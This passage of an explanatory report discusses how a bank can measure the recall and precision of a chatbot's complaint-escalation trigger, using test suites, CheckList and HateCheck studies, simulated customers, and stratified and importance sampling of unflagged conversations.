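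In the earlier example of the bank's month, the trigger fired 1,200 times, and 900 of those firings were for real complaints. If there were 1,000 complaints in all, recall was 90%. If 3,000 customers with routine questions also claim to be complaining, the trigger fires 4,200 times and precision drops from 75% to 21%. At five minutes per firing, the reading time rises from 100 hours to 350.

The trigger's recall is still 90%, but if staff have only 100 hours and take conversations in no particular order, they will read 1,200 of the 4,200 flagged conversations and reach about 257 of the 900 complaints among them. Counting the complaints the trigger missed, only 26% of customers who complained get a timely human response. Reviewers who find nearly four false alarms for every complaint may also start to skim, which would lower the figure further.

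The usual reactions to users gaming the trigger can make matters worse. If the bank removes "lawyer" from its keyword list, it also misses the customer whose lawyer really is about to write. The bank could also make the route to a human harder to find. Similarly, staff in a very deprived area told Archer and colleagues that the practice there did not display its online form clearly, perhaps to cut down on inappropriate requests. Staff elsewhere described patients who "bombard us with repeated messages", but attributed this to severe anxiety or poor mental health, so frequent firings don't always mean that users are gaming the trigger.

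It is better to remove customers' reason to make false complaints. If "agent" leads to a long queue and "lawyer" to a short one, customers will learn to type "lawyer". If a bank connects anyone who asks for a human and lets staff set the priority after a quick look, customers gain nothing from a false complaint. Twilio found that only 47% of brands offer an easy way to escalate at any point. The bank should also log requests for a human separately from complaints, or the large number of requests will distort its estimate of how many customers are complaining.

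### Complaints written with AI

AI writing tools let a customer produce a long formal complaint in seconds, usually with no intention of gaming anything. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026), by the chief operating officer of the Financial Ombudsman Service, reports that in a small sample of cases, AI appeared to have written or heavily assisted up to a third of the responses to the Ombudsman's initial assessments. Some were helpful, but others rambled or cited invented laws and past decisions, and caseworkers had to check them. In the most extreme cases, professional representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

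In 2026 the consumer organisation Which? passed the warning on to its readers and advised them to check AI drafts for accuracy, length and tone. It described the sample as one of "recent complaints", which makes the finding sound broader than it was. Harris counted replies from people already in a dispute, who have more reason to write at length than someone opening a chat with a bank. Harris called the problem "not yet a major operational issue" for the sector.

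*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from January 2022 to August 2024. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 18% of financial consumer complaints showed signs of AI assistance by late 2024. The share is probably higher now.

It is less clear that AI is increasing the number of complaints. The Ombudsman received 53,600 between April and June 2026, only 600 more than in the previous quarter. International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* attributes the rise largely to fraud and scams. The Ombudsman expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026). That would be 27% more than the 214,600 it reported for 2025/26 in *Financial Ombudsman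 resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, but totals vary widely with scandals such as the one over motor finance. At the Property Ombudsman, complaints in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% above the same period in 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, lists AI drafting as one cause, alongside housing reform and greater awareness of rights. AI may also discourage people from complaining. Rose reported in *LeO* (2026) that research for the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, found this to be the more likely effect.

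Even if the trigger fires no more often, longer text can fill the reviewers' day. If a third of the bank's 1,200 firings took 20 minutes to read instead of five, total reading time would double from 100 hours to 200.

AI drafting tools could raise or lower recall. Any trigger, even a keyword list, can easily catch a draft that begins "I wish to raise a formal complaint". But a tool that tidies up "Third month in a row" may remove the reproach, as a formal paraphrase can. It can also turn a simple question about a fee into a stern letter that quotes the FCA's rules, which can set off the complaint trigger, the regulator trigger or both. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* cites evidence that the language of AI-assisted complaints is measurably different, so a classifier trained on chats from 2022 may be badly calibrated for them. The bank can check by having several AI tools redraft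 a few hundred known complaints and ordinary questions, then asking reviewers to label the results afresh.

Ignoring a message because it shows signs of AI writing would be a mistake. Harris points out that AI tools help people with language or literacy barriers, and some vulnerable customers, explain what has happened to them. A message that states a grievance is still a complaint even if it also cites an invented law, because the British definition covers complaints "whether justified or not".

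## What does a passing test suite show?

Before the bank switches on its complaint trigger, someone will probably write a list of messages, decide what the trigger should do with each one, and run them all. Programmers call each of these checks a unit test. Each one pairs a fixed message or conversation with an expected verdict, and the trigger passes if its verdict matches.

| Message | Expected verdict | Why the bank keeps this test |
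|---|---|---|
| "I want to make a complaint about this fee." | Fire | A trigger that misses this is broken |
| "Third month in a row. Two of your people told me it was sorted." | Fire | An earlier version missed it |
| "My lawyer needs a statement for the house purchase." | Silent | An earlier version raised a false alarm |
| "Your adverts are irritating." | Silent | The rule has an exception for adverts |
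| "Your advert said no fees and you've charged me £12." | Fire | The exception doesn't cover charges |

Such tests are good at catching regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. If the bank edits its keyword list, or a supplier replaces the model behind an LLM judge, running the same tests before and after shows which verdicts changed. The bank should compare the results test by test, because two versions can each pass 95 tests out of 100 and fail different ones.

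Writing tests also settles what a rule means. Two managers can both approve "escalate complaints, except about adverts" but disagree about the last row of the table, and they will find that out when they have to fill in the expected verdict. The last two rows show a good way to check an exception, which is to pair a message that falls under it with a similar one that doesn't.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends suites of this kind and notes that they give a company evidence that it has tested known high-risk behaviour. It also warns that a fixed set goes stale as models and usage change, so someone has to keep adding tests.

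None of these uses requires the suite to measure recall, but readers can easily take "all tests passed" as the much stronger claim that the trigger catches nearly every complaint.

### What 60 passes can rule out

If the trigger misses a share *p* of complaints and the bank tests it on *n* complaints picked independently, the chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 5% and 60 tests, that chance is 4.6%. A higher miss rate would make it even lower, so if the trigger passes all 60 tests, the bank can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than 5%.

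For *n* tests, the limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Complaints tested, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate | Possible misses in a month with 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 60 | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

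Drug regulators rely on the same rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If a side effect never appears in a trial with *n* patients, its risk could still be as high as 3/*n*.

The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work when every test passes. It uses the standard error √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tests. If all 60 tests pass, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the trigger never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items.

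Only test messages that should set off the trigger count towards the limit on misses. If a suite has 60 of these and 40 that should not set it off, passing all 100 puts upper limits of 5% on the miss rate and 7.5% on the false-alarm rate. In a month with 99,000 complaint-free conversations, a 7.5% rate would produce about 7,400 false alarms. To show that the trigger raises fewer than 100, the bank would need about 3,000 harmless test messages without a single false alarm.

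The calculation also assumes that the tests had no influence on the trigger. In practice, a team runs the suite, sees four failures, edits the prompt, and repeats this until everything passes. The final 60 out of 60 shows only that the trigger works on those 60 messages. To establish a 5% limit on misses among new messages, the bank needs to test the trigger on messages that nobody used while editing the prompt.

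### A thousand tests from 40 scenarios

Writing 1,000 test messages by hand is tedious, so the bank might write 40 scenarios and have a language model paraphrase each one 25 times. The paraphrases of one scenario are not independent, because a trigger that recognises a grievance about a repeated fee in one wording will probably recognise it in most of the others. So even if the trigger catches all 1,000 messages, the bank cannot use the 3/*n* rule to conclude that the miss rate is at most 0.3%.

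The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much information such groups lose, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies Kish's formula to AI tests. The design effect is

1 + ρ(*k* − 1)

where *k* is the number of tests per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. At a ρ of 0, the result on one paraphrase gives no clue to the others. At a ρ of 1, all 25 pass or fail together. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 24 = 15.4, and the 1,000 tests are worth about 1,000/15.4 = 65 independent ones. The limit on the miss rate is then about 3/65, or 4.6%, hardly better than with 60 unrelated messages.

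Adding more paraphrases of each scenario barely helps. With 1,000 per scenario, or 40,000 tests in all, the suite would be equivalent to about 67 independent tests. If the bank instead wrote 200 scenarios with five paraphrases each, the suite would still have 1,000 tests, but the design effect would be 3.4, so it would be equivalent to about 294 independent tests and the limit would fall to about 1%.

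Real test sets show the same effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a set of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The true standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating all 2,500 questions as independent. That is a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05, and 9,622 questions gave as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

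The bank can't estimate ρ from a suite with no failures, because there is no variation to measure. It could use results from an earlier version of the trigger that failed some tests. Otherwise the safe assumption is that ρ is 1, which means counting scenarios and not paraphrases. Forty scenarios then give a limit of 7.5%.

### Tests in the rule's own words

Even 3,000 independent passes put an upper limit on the miss rate only for messages like those in the suite. The person who wrote the trigger "the customer expresses dissatisfaction with the bank's service" is likely to write tests with similar wording, such as "I am dissatisfied with your service." The lawyers who searched STAIRS also had trouble anticipating other people's wording.

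Suppose the trigger catches 99% of complaints that customers state outright and 50% of those they imply. If 40% of the bank's complaints are implied, the trigger misses about 21% of all complaints. Now suppose the author writes 60 tests that all state the complaint outright. The trigger has a 55% chance (0.99^60) of passing them all. A perfect score would seem to limit the miss rate to 5%, about a quarter of the true rate.

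People who haven't read the rule can write better tests. The bank could tell ten employees about the fee and the broken promises and ask each to type what they would say to the assistant. It could also take complaints received by phone or letter and reword them as those customers might have typed them in a chat. Both methods widen the vocabulary of the tests, but only a sample of real conversations can reproduce the mix of messages in live traffic.

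### Running each test more than once

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same message, so passing a test once doesn't show that it will pass again. If a judge has a 90% chance of firing on each of the suite's 60 complaints, its chance of passing the whole suite in one run is only 0.2%. But if the team reruns each failed test until it passes, as programmers often do with flaky tests, the suite will soon show 60 out of 60 for a trigger that misses one complaint in ten.

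The bank should instead record in how many runs the trigger fires. Firing in ten out of ten runs is reassuring, but it still allows a miss rate of up to 26% on that message. (The 3/*n* rule gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small *n*.) Repeated runs also can't replace more messages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, treats all runs of one question as a single group, so 60 messages run ten times each don't count as 600 tests. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, running it four times reduces it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

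Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature just to get steadier scores. Suppose the judge fires on a complaint in 60% of live runs. In a test at a temperature of zero, it would fire nearly every time, so the test would pass even though the judge would still miss that complaint in 40% of live runs.

### CheckList

One response to the problem of coverage is to plan the suite around the things that a system has to understand. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList, which asks testers to fill in a grid. The rows are abilities such as handling negation, typing errors or the order of events. The columns are three types of test, shown here with invented banking examples:

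| Type | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A simple message gets the right verdict | "I used to be happy with you, but not now" is a complaint |
| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the verdict alone | Replacing "Leeds branch" with "Cardiff branch" |
| Directional | A relevant change moves the score the right way | Adding "and nobody has replied" should not lower the complaint score |

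The researchers used CheckList to test commercial tools from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate whether a text is positive or negative. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", they failed between 90% and 100% of the tests. A BERT model failed 85% of them, although it was 91.5% accurate on the sentences with negation in a standard test set. The standard set missed the weakness because a model could classify most of those sentences correctly without handling the negation.

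Microsoft's own team then spent about five hours testing its product with the method. The product had already been through many rounds of bug reports and fixes, but the team still found many faults it hadn't known about. One of its test ideas was "There was no AC", which is negative only if the writer expected air conditioning. Similarly, a bank customer who writes "There was no call back" is complaining because they expected a call.

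In a separate experiment, 18 people experienced with language software had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The table gives averages per person.

| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| List of abilities and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

People given the list of abilities found more than twice as many bugs. Templates, which generate many sentences by filling in blanks, increased the total number of examples about fiftyfold but helped each person find less than one extra bug on average. With six people in each group, that small gain could be due to chance. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people without templates sometimes tested the right idea with too little variety to expose a fault. Still, a bank with a few hours for testing would do better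 to think of new kinds of complaint than to generate more examples of the same kind.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a similar suite, *HateCheck*, for hate speech detectors. They based the tests on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. The suite has 29 tests with 3,728 short messages. Eighteen tests cover different ways of expressing hate, and the other 11 cover harmless messages that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

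The table shows the share of messages that three systems classified correctly. The BERT model is the better of two that the researchers trained, Perspective is from Google, and SiftNinja is from Two Hat.

| Type of message | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open expression of hatred | 89% | 99% | 8% |
| Implied insult | 71% | 85% | 0% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 13% | 4% | 96% |
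| Condemnation that quotes hate | 27% | 16% | 80% |
| All hateful messages | 76% | 90% | 9% |
| All harmless messages | 36% | 48% | 87% |

All three systems did worse on implied insults than on open hatred. BERT and Perspective also seem to have reacted to hostile phrases regardless of the words around them. A complaint trigger with this fault would fire on "No complaints from me, thanks." These systems date from 2020 and early 2021, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform, but the pairs of hateful and harmless messages are still a good model for a bank's test suite.

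*HateCheck* is also a good example of grouped tests. Most of its messages come from 421 templates, each filled in with seven target groups such as women, Muslims and immigrants. Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group, so changing the group probably made little difference to its verdicts. If so, the bank would learn little more about Perspective from all 2,947 templated messages than from 421. The repetition was useful for BERT, whose accuracy was 35% on messages about women and about 70% or more for each of the other groups. Repeating a scenario is worthwhile when the part that changes might affect the verdict.

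The researchers left out messages without a clear label, including humour, and messages that depend on earlier ones. Ten annotators checked the labels, and the researchers dropped the few messages on which too many disagreed, along with everything from the same templates. These exclusions make a failure easy to interpret, but a bank that followed the same policy would drop many of its implied complaints. Röttger and colleagues say that a good score "only reveals the absence of a particular weakness", and recommend using the suite alongside real data.

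### Does fixing a failed test fix anything else?

A trigger that fails a test can be trained on similar examples. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) did this with BERT models, each time holding back some of the HateCheck tests. Training improved accuracy on a held-back test if the model had seen related ones. For example, training on negated threats could help with negated compliments. Accuracy did not improve when they held back a whole group, such as everything involving negation. Performance on real tweets, measured by macro F1, fell. For one hateful tweet, a model's estimated probability that it was hateful dropped from 98% before the extra training to 0.2% afterwards.

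A year later, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) extended the experiment to three other tasks, using the CheckList tests. The paper combines each pass rate with accuracy on ordinary data in a single score, from which the pass rates below can be recovered. The models in the last three columns were trained on a mixture of ordinary data and tests.

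| Task | Before training on tests | Kinds of test seen in training | One kind held back | Whole group held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative? | 61% | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 63% | 96% | 68% | 60% |
| Questions about a passage | 56% | 98% | 54% | 52% |

On the last two of the three tasks, the models did slightly worse than before training on kinds of test they hadn't seen. A team that looked only at the kinds it had trained on would miss this and think it had nearly solved all three tasks.

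After ordinary training, further training on the tests alone could badly damage a model's performance on ordinary questions. One reading-comprehension model trained this way passed about 90% of the tests, but its share of exactly correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 85% to 4%. Mixing ordinary data into the second round of training prevented this drop.

These were BERT models, and a bank with an LLM judge would more likely edit the prompt than retrain a model, so the size of the effect may differ. After a fix, the bank can still run the same check, using kinds of test that the person making the fix hasn't seen and a batch of ordinary conversations. If only the failed test improves, the fix is probably too narrow.

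### NatWest's triage agent

*Helping Customers in Distress* reports handoff precision and recall above 90% at the British bank NatWest. The bank's agent asks customers about a suspicious payment and classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. A second LLM-based agent watches for reasons to move the customer to another channel, such as signs of vulnerability or a wish to end the chat.

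NatWest used about 3,000 simulated cases, based on phone call transcripts, to measure how accurately the agent classified cases. The best model improved on the older phone menu system by 30.6%. The handoff figures come from a separate set of "conditional trigger phrases", whose size the paper does not give. If the set contained 20 phrases that should cause a handoff and the agent caught 18, the true recall on such phrases could be between about 70% and 97%. With 180 out of 200, the range would be about 85% to 93%.

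The result is good evidence that the agent recognises most of the phrases NatWest thought to include, and usually ignores the others in the set. It doesn't measure recall on real customers, who may gradually reveal that they are vulnerable, or never use a phrase NatWest would have listed.

The precision figure also depends on what share of the phrases in the test set should cause a handoff. If half of them should, and precision and recall were both exactly 90%, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 8% in live chats where 1% of conversations need a handoff.

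Some automatic grading is weak on the judgments that matter most for escalation triggers. NatWest had GPT-4.1 grade conversations and compared its yes-or-no ratings with those of human experts. The model and the experts agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, compared with the 50% expected if both had rated by coin toss.

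### Simulated customers

NatWest could, in principle, measure handoffs on its simulated customers too. Each is a language model with instructions built from a real call, the customer's details and the transactions involved. NatWest reports that the simulated customers' messages mirrored real conversations, but gives no figures. Also, the original callers were speaking to a person, and people may express themselves differently when typing to a machine.

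Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The people and the simulators dealt with the same AI agent. GPT-4o differed from the people in several ways:

| Share of customer messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 29% |
| Polite | 49% | 15% |
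| Uncertain in tone | 15% | 7% |
| Switching to a different approach | 19% | 8% |

Simulators also tended to supply names and order numbers at once, and they accused the agent of failure less often than people did. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

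The human participants were paid to play a role, and none had really lost a booking or a refund. Real customers are probably angrier, so they may differ from the simulators more than the participants did.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The study also recruited people in four countries for 18 of the tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Some of that difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the study sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each and had only three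 tasks at each success level.

The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated and human results also differed more for the second group, by an average of 20 points compared with 12. A bank that tests only with simulated customers could overlook a trigger that works badly for people who write in a particular dialect.

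Both studies measured whether an agent completed a task, and simulated customers could make a complaint trigger seem either more or less reliable than it is. A simulated customer who sets out every fact makes a grievance easier to recognise, but one who stays polite may never express it. The bank can use simulators to compare many versions of a trigger cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

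## How can recall be estimated from the conversations that did not trigger?

Test suites and simulated customers can't show how many complaints the trigger misses in a live month, and reviewers usually see only the conversations where it fired. In the running example, staff have read all 1,200 conversations that triggered and found 900 complaints, but nobody has read the other 98,800.

Reading all 98,800 at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. The bank can estimate recall by reading a sample instead.

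### Reading 1,000 silent conversations

Suppose the bank picks 1,000 of the silent conversations at random, and reviewers find four complaints in them. The estimate takes four steps:

1. The complaint rate in the sample is 4/1,000, or 0.4%.
2. If the rate is the same in all 98,800 silent conversations, the trigger missed about 395 complaints.
3. With the 900 it caught, that makes about 1,295 complaints in the month.
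4. Recall is 900/1,295, or about 70%.

The sample contained only four complaints, and another sample could easily have contained one or eight. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.11% to 1.02%. At the lower rate, only 2.5% of samples would contain four or more complaints, and at the higher rate, only 2.5% would contain four or fewer. These rates correspond to about 108 and 1,009 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 47% to 89%.

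More reading narrows the interval. The table assumes that the rate in the sample stays at 0.4%.

| Silent conversations read | Complaints found | Reading time | Likely range of misses | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 83 hours | 108–1,009 | 47–89% |
| 2,500 | 10 | 208 hours | 190–725 | 55–83% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 417 hours | 242–610 | 60–79% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 833 hours | 283–537 | 63–76% |

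If a sample of 1,000 conversations contains no complaints, the complaint rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/*n* rule. That would mean 296 misses, so the bank could claim only that recall is at least 75%. To claim 90%, it would need nearly 3,000 conversations without a complaint.

When missed conversations are this rare, a second check of every conversation marked as a miss is essential. If a single reviewer wrongly marks 0.5% of conversations, as in the earlier example, they would add about five false misses to the four real ones, and the recall estimate would fall from 70% to about 50%.

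### Looking harder where misses are likely

Most of those 83 hours go to conversations that are obviously not complaints. Stratified sampling reduces this waste by dividing the conversations into groups and sampling each group separately. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) points out that if every item in a group had the same label, labeling one item would reveal the rest. The more uniform the bank's groups are, the fewer labels it needs. In the paper's tests of estimating classifier accuracy, stratifying by the classifier's own scores cut the variance of the estimate by more than 65% in several cases.

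The bank needs a second score to form the groups. If the trigger is a keyword list, the score could come from a classifier or an LLM judge that returns a probability. Suppose the bank ranks the conversations that did not trigger by this score and reads 500 from the top 5% and 500 from the rest.

| | Conversations | Read | Complaints found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring 5% | 4,940 | 500 | 35 | 346 |
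| The rest | 93,860 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated recall is now 900/1,246, or 72%. The top group is well measured, since 35 complaints in 500 conversations imply about 240 to 475 misses. If those were the only misses, recall would be between 65% and 79%, about as narrow a range as 10,000 random labels would give.

But finding no complaints in 500 conversations from the rest is compatible with a complaint rate of up to 0.6% there, or 563 of the 93,860 conversations. With 346 misses in the top group and 563 in the rest, recall would be only 50%. Even a low rate matters because the low-scoring group is 19 times as large as the top group. Blair and Maron looked for missing documents only where they expected to find them, so their recall figures were also upper limits.

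The bank should therefore spend more of its reading time on the low-scoring bulk than its intuition suggests. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each group's share is proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *N* is the size of the group and *p* its complaint rate. If the rate is 7% in the top group and only 0.05% in the rest, the rest would contain about 47 misses, or 12% of the total. It should still get 62% of the labels.

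A second score that tends to overlook the same conversations as the trigger makes matters worse, because it pushes the misses into the bulk. Silcock and Löwe (2026) show how this can happen in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a set of social media comments. To imitate a keyword search that finds only part of a category, they started from examples that all targeted Muslims, then used different strategies to select further comments for labelling. Selecting the comments whose classification was most uncertain, a common strategy, produced a classifier that recognised only 2% of the hate speech against other religions, compared with 55% when the selected comments were unlike those already labelled. On a set of news articles, most strategies found the missing subgroup, so the problem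 depends on the material. A bank that trains its second score on complaints that the trigger caught runs the same risk of missing implied complaints.

### Recall under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall. They built a ten-keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million news comments that people had labelled. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

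Among the comments that the filter let through, 4.1% were toxic. Wei and colleagues asked how many labels it would take to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence. For a random sample, the answer is

*n* = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − *p*)/*p*

or about 2,250 labels. Stratified sampling needed up to half as many. The best practical version had three parts:

1. A language model trained to detect toxicity scored the comments, and software divided them into equal-sized groups by score.
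2. People labelled a small pilot sample from each group.
3. The groups that varied most in the pilot received most of the remaining labels.

Before the third step, the method adds one toxic and one harmless imaginary comment to each pilot so that it doesn't neglect a group whose pilot contained no toxic comments.

The bank's problem is harder because *n* rises as the rate falls. At a rate of 0.4%, the formula gives about 23,900 labels, which would yield a recall interval of roughly 66% to 74%. Even if stratification halved the work, about 1,000 hours of reading would remain. Most banks would be better off accepting a wider interval.

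A poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. The score only determines which group a conversation belongs to. The bank still samples at random within each group, has people label the conversations, and weights each group by its size. If the bank's second score were pure noise, both groups would have a complaint rate of about 0.4%, and the estimated number of misses would still be right on average. But half the labels would go to a group with 5% of the conversations, so the estimate from 1,000 labels would be only about as precise as one from 550 conversations sampled at random from the whole pool.

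Wei and colleagues also estimated what share of personal attacks moderators removed on six Reddit forums. They labelled 400 visible comments from each forum, 50 from each of eight score groups. Estimated recall ranged from 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. They calculated that stratifying by score would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, although they had trained the scoring model on a different forum.

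The recall figures are upper limits, because Wei and colleagues had no text for many removed comments and counted every removal as a personal attack. This matters most on r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only one in ten removals there was for a personal attack, recall would be about 34%. The bank avoids this problem because its staff read every conversation that sets off the trigger.

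The published intervals also look too narrow. The estimate that 1.5% of visible comments on r/legaladvice were personal attacks corresponds to six comments out of 400. In a random sample, that count is compatible with rates from about 0.6% to 3.2%. Stratification should narrow that range somewhat, but not to the published 1.25% to 1.75%.

### Giving each conversation its own chance

Importance sampling takes the idea further by giving every conversation its own probability of selection. If *qᵢ* is the chance that a given draw picks conversation *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise, then after *n* draws

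estimated misses = (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢ*/*qᵢ*

If all 98,800 conversations that did not trigger are equally likely to be drawn, each complaint found in a sample of 1,000 represents 98.8 missed complaints. A complaint that was ten times as likely to be drawn represents 9.88. Dividing by the probability of being drawn corrects for the bank's oversampling of suspicious conversations.

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Low-Shot Validation* to test image classifiers on rare categories. When measuring recall, it is best to select each unflagged item with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being a true case. The bank should therefore pick a conversation with a 4% chance of being a complaint twice as often as one with a 1% chance.

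Those probabilities have to be estimated, and raw scores are often badly calibrated. Poms and colleagues labeled a batch of ten examples, used the labels to recalibrate the scores, drew a larger batch with the new probabilities, and repeated the process. Their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. With 100 labels, it estimated a classifier's F1 with a variance of 0.005, which is a standard error of about seven percentage points. That is good for so few labels, but a margin of two standard errors is still about 14 points either way.

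Poms and colleagues used one shortcut that would be a mistake for the bank. To save labels, they sampled only from the highest-scoring items and widened the range with each round. For the bank, the first round would cover the top 7,200 of the 100,000 conversations. They acknowledge that this can undersample misses, and accept a slight bias in return for a large drop in variance. That was reasonable for images, where most true cases scored high. But a complaint trigger may miss whole kinds of complaint that also score low, and this shortcut would hide them.

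Low-scoring conversations can distort the recall estimate even when the bank includes them. If a conversation is ten times less likely than average to be drawn and turns out to be a complaint, it counts as 988 misses, enough by itself to reduce an estimated recall of 70% to about 40%. The bank can prevent this by making half its draws completely at random, so that no complaint counts as more than about 198 misses.

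Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. They divide the data into groups, give each group labels in proportion to its size, and use importance sampling within it. The estimated error rate is

Σ *wⱼ* × (1/*nⱼ*) Σ *z* × *p*/*q*

where *wⱼ* is group *j*'s share of the data, *nⱼ* is its number of labels, *z* is 1 for an error, and *p* and *q* are an item's chances of selection under random sampling and under the chosen scheme. Their method estimates error rates, not recall. But every error in a silent conversation is a miss, so the bank can apply it to the silent conversations directly.

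The table shows how many random labels each label was worth in four of their tests.

| Data and number of labels | Stratified | Importance sampling | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer records, 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Private company data, 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private company data, 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The private data is the most relevant to the bank because it had 342,035 records and an error rate of 0.44%. If the bank achieved the same sixfold gain with 1,000 labels, its recall interval would shrink from 47–89% to about 60–78%. The bank might gain less, because these results were selected from a larger set of configurations and it would have to choose its groups and probabilities without knowing which would work best. The combination helped most on the breast cancer data, where importance sampling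 alone did slightly worse than random sampling. But on another set of digits with 80 labels, each label was worth 3.44 random labels with importance sampling alone and only 2.20 with the combination.

### Can an LLM do the reading?

A language model could label all 98,800 silent conversations for far less than human reviewers would cost. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. They report that LLM labels cost less than a tenth as much as human review and arrive about 15 times faster, with decisions of similar quality.

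The difficulty is that misses are rare, so even a small share of false alarms can outnumber them. Sensitivity is the labeller's recall, and specificity is the share of ordinary conversations that it correctly passes. If the true complaint rate is *t*, the labeller will flag

observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

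*t* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the LLM flags 1.5% of the silent conversations, or 1,482, and has a sensitivity of 90%. The result depends heavily on its specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected complaint rate | Misses | Recall of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.5% | 1,482 | 38% |
| 99.5% | 1.12% | 1,104 | 45% |
| 99.0% | 0.56% | 555 | 62% |
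| 98.5% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

At a specificity of 98.5%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. At 98%, the formula gives a negative number of complaints. The bank has to measure specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point to know which row applies. If people check 1,000 ordinary conversations and find that the LLM wrongly flagged ten, its specificity could be from about 98.2% to 99.5%, a range that covers the last three rows.

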